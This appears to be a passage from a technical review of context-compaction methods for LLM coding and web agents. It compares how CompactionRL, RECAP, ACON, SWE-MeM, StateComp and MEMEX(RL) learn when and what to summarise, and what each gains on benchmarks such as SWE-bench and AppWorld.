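| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5 | 13.5 | 59.8 | 21.3 |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 48.2 | 12.4 | 62.5 | 23.6 |
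| CompactionRL, summaries not trained | 54.5 | 12.4 | 64.5 | 21.7 |
| CompactionRL | 56.0 | 20.2 | 66.4 | 26.2 |

On SWE-bench, most of the gain came from training the models to work after a compaction. Training the summaries as well added less than two points, or three to four tasks. On Terminal-Bench, the models gained almost nothing until training included the summaries. This fits Satish and colleagues' suspicion that terminal tasks depend on earlier outputs that an agent can't recover by rereading code. Trained summaries became longer and more detailed, while untrained ones shrank. Li and colleagues say the method was used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

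The result of a whole task is a noisy signal of how good any one summary was, since many later steps also affect the result. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026), published in November, adds a more direct signal, based on the idea that a good summary should leave the agent acting as it would have with its full history.

To measure this, the program takes the text that the agent wrote after a compaction. For each token, it compares the probabilities the model gives with the summary in its context (p) and with the original history there instead (q), using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

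KL(p‖q) = Σ p × log(p/q)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose the agent must choose between two files. With the full history it would pick the right one 90% of the time, but with the summary it picks each 50% of the time. The divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the summary made no difference, the divergence would be zero. Training penalizes the summary for the total divergence over all the tokens. The program also pushes the agent's actions after compaction towards those it would have taken with the full history.

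With Qwen3.5-4B and a limit of 32,000 tokens, RECAP solved 51.1% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8% for training on task success alone. On BrowseComp-Plus, it scored 62.8%, compared with 58.2%. Both parts of the method seem necessary, since penalising the summaries alone gave 47.9% and 56.7% on the two benchmarks, and training only the later actions gave 47.1% and 60.3%.

The same model did even better without compaction, scoring 55.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 63.8% on BrowseComp-Plus when it had 128,000 tokens in both training and testing. But behavior with the full history may not always be the right target to copy, since Xia and colleagues found that search agents give up more often as their history grows. A summary that made an agent keep going would count as a distortion under this measure. RECAP limits this risk by keeping task success as the main reward.

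### Improving the instructions instead of the model

Reinforcement learning needs access to a model's weights, which users of closed models don't have. In *ACON*, Kang and colleagues improve the instructions for writing the summary without changing the model or the threshold.

They ran an agent on training tasks with and without compression and picked out the tasks it solved only without compression. For each of these, another model compared the two histories and described what the summary had lost. A model then used these descriptions to write several new versions of the compression instructions, and they kept the version that worked best on the failed tasks. In an optional second round, they took tasks that the agent solved with compression, found which parts of each summary it had used, and changed the instructions to produce shorter summaries.

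On AppWorld, GPT-4.1 solved 51.2% of the tasks after the first round and 56.5% after both, compared with 43.5% with the general summary prompt and 56.0% without compression. Every compressed run used the same threshold, so the 13-point gain over the general prompt came entirely from the wording of the instructions. Rewriting them cost less than $2, on top of about $20 for the training runs.

The average hides a loss on hard tasks. With the improved instructions, the agent solved three more of the 57 easy tasks and four more of the 48 medium ones than it did without compression, but six fewer of the 63 hard ones. It also took 22.8 steps on average instead of 16.1. On OfficeBench, the second round lowered the score from 74.7% to 72.6%, compared with 76.8% for the full history. Kang and colleagues recommend the second round only where tool outputs are very repetitive.

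In their tests, lower thresholds still led to more frequent compression and worse accuracy, while higher ones preserved accuracy but saved less.

### Choosing what to remove

All the methods so far replace nearly the whole history with one summary. A coding agent might do better to remove a long test log from the middle and keep the code it read earlier. In SWE-MeM, the agent can do this by naming the first and last steps of the span to replace. It also writes the summary of that span and a note of the remaining work, which the program puts at the end of the context.

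To produce training runs, Gao and colleagues let the agent work on tasks while GPT-5.1 decided when to compress early and wrote the calls. GPT-5.1 chose to compress early after a finished subtask, during a run of uninformative output, or when the agent seemed distracted. The program also forced calls as space ran out, which could happen once 20% of the budget was left and was certain at 5%. They fine-tuned the agent and then trained it with reinforcement learning, which gave no credit for some faulty calls even in successful runs, such as those whose summaries removed more than 80% or less than 20% of the chosen span.

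With a context limit of 32,000 tokens, the trained Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 60.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Without compaction, the untrained model solved 38.6% with the same limit and 51.6% with 256,000 tokens. But it reached 58.4% when GPT-5.1 managed its context during the test. So most of the gain was available without training the agent, and training mainly removed the need for GPT-5.1.

*StateComp* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) moves the choice out of the agent. A separate classifier, called a router, reads the hidden states of a small frozen model and predicts which past steps the agent no longer needs in full. An error message, for instance, matters until the agent has found the cause and written it down. The training labels mark the earliest point at which each step became safe to replace. Only 6% of the 244,526 examples were labelled safe to replace, which suggests that most of an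 agent's history is still useful at any given moment, if the labelling model was right.

StateComp's router compresses only when at least four steps in a row look safe to compress and together hold at least 1,000 tokens. On 260 office, coding, security and web tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateComp cut token use by 52% with almost no change in the average score (70.3 instead of 69.9). The router is not very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.71. Nobody has tested the same size rules with a simpler way of picking steps, such as age, so it isn't clear how much the router's predictions add. The cost may also fall by less than the token count, because each replacement in the middle of the history breaks the prompt cache.

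On a subset of 40 tasks, StateComp scored 71.5 and SelfCompact 65.9. The SelfCompact score and several others match those in the study of hidden-state signals by Wang, Yao and colleagues, so the two papers probably share their baseline runs and shouldn't count as separate evidence against SelfCompact.

### Learning to fetch text back

Neither SWE-MeM nor StateComp lets the agent recover what it has removed. *MEMEX(RL)* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to keep an archive. When the agent compacts its context, it writes a short summary and a list of labels with descriptions, and the program stores the full text under those labels. The agent can later retrieve the exact text by its label. To archive a passage, it only has to quote a few words from the start, middle and end, and the program copies the rest. MemGPT's agent has to search its stores for evicted messages, whereas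 this one sees a list of what it has saved.

The reward is task success minus penalties for badly formed calls, for repeating a call whose result can't have changed, and for letting the context grow past 8,000 tokens. The last penalty is the overshoot as a fraction of the limit, averaged over all steps and capped at 1. An agent that spent half its steps at 12,000 tokens and the rest below 8,000 would lose 0.25.

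Training raised the share of household tasks that Qwen3-30B solved in a modified ALFWorld from 24.2% to 85.6%. The trained model compacted its context about three times per task, down from 6.5, and fetched archived text six or seven times, up from once. The longest context in a run fell from an average of 16,900 tokens to 9,600.

The game was modified to require an archive. The agent could look around the room only once, and the program cut every summary to 300 tokens, so the agent had to store the names of the locations and fetch them later. The experiment shows that an agent can learn to do this, but it compares the trained agent only with the same agent before training. An agent with an ordinary summary or the full history might have done well in the unmodified game.

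### What learned timing adds

The table sorts these systems by which decisions they learn. "Fixed" means that a rule makes the decision.

| System | When to compact | Which part to replace | What to write | How it learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACON | Fixed | Fixed | Learned | Rewritten instructions |
| CompactionRL | Fixed | Fixed | Learned | Reinforcement learning |
| RECAP | Fixed | Fixed | Learned | Reinforcement learning |
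| SWE-Compressor | Learned | Fixed | Learned | Fine-tuning |
| AutoCompact | Learned | Fixed | Learned | Both |
| Memex(RL) | Learned | Fixed | Learned, with labels | Reinforcement learning |
| SWE-MeM | Learned | Learned | Learned | Both |
| StateComp | Learned, by a router | Learned, by a router | Fixed | Separate classifier |
| CTXAgent | Model decides | Model decides | Model decides | No training |

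Only two of the systems that learn when to compress have been tested against a version that uses a threshold instead and changes little else. In the SWE-Compressor experiment with ordinary training runs, the agent solved six more tasks out of 500 when it chose its own timing. When Gao and colleagues replaced the agent's trigger in SWE-MeM with a threshold and kept the rest of the design, the score fell to 57.4%, at most 2.8 points below the full method. Summarising the whole history instead of a chosen span lowered the full method's score by about as much, to 57.6%. These effects are smaller than the 6.5 points that separated the best and worst summariser in Li and colleagues' test, or the 13 points that ACON gained by rewriting a prompt, although those experiments used other models and tasks.

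The trained agents also make little use of their freedom to choose when to manage their context. Only 14.7% of the calls that SWE-MeM's 30-billion-parameter model made came early, and the rest came when space was short. The figure was 4.1% before a second stage of fine-tuning aimed at early calls. Memex(RL) shows its agent the token count and the limit at every step and penalises it for exceeding the limit, so the agent partly learns to follow a threshold.

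Some of the strongest closed models chose sensible moments to manage their context in CTXAgent with only a prompt, so they may not need training for this. Busch and colleagues also ran the models without the context tools. With the tools, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol cut the cost of a session by 16% to 58%. Their scores fell a few percent on mixed sessions and rose on harder ones, which included long repository and terminal tasks. Claude Fable 5.1's score fell 11% on the harder sessions. Each figure rests on three sessions, and the comparison agent never compacted its context, so the figures only compare managing the context with not managing it.
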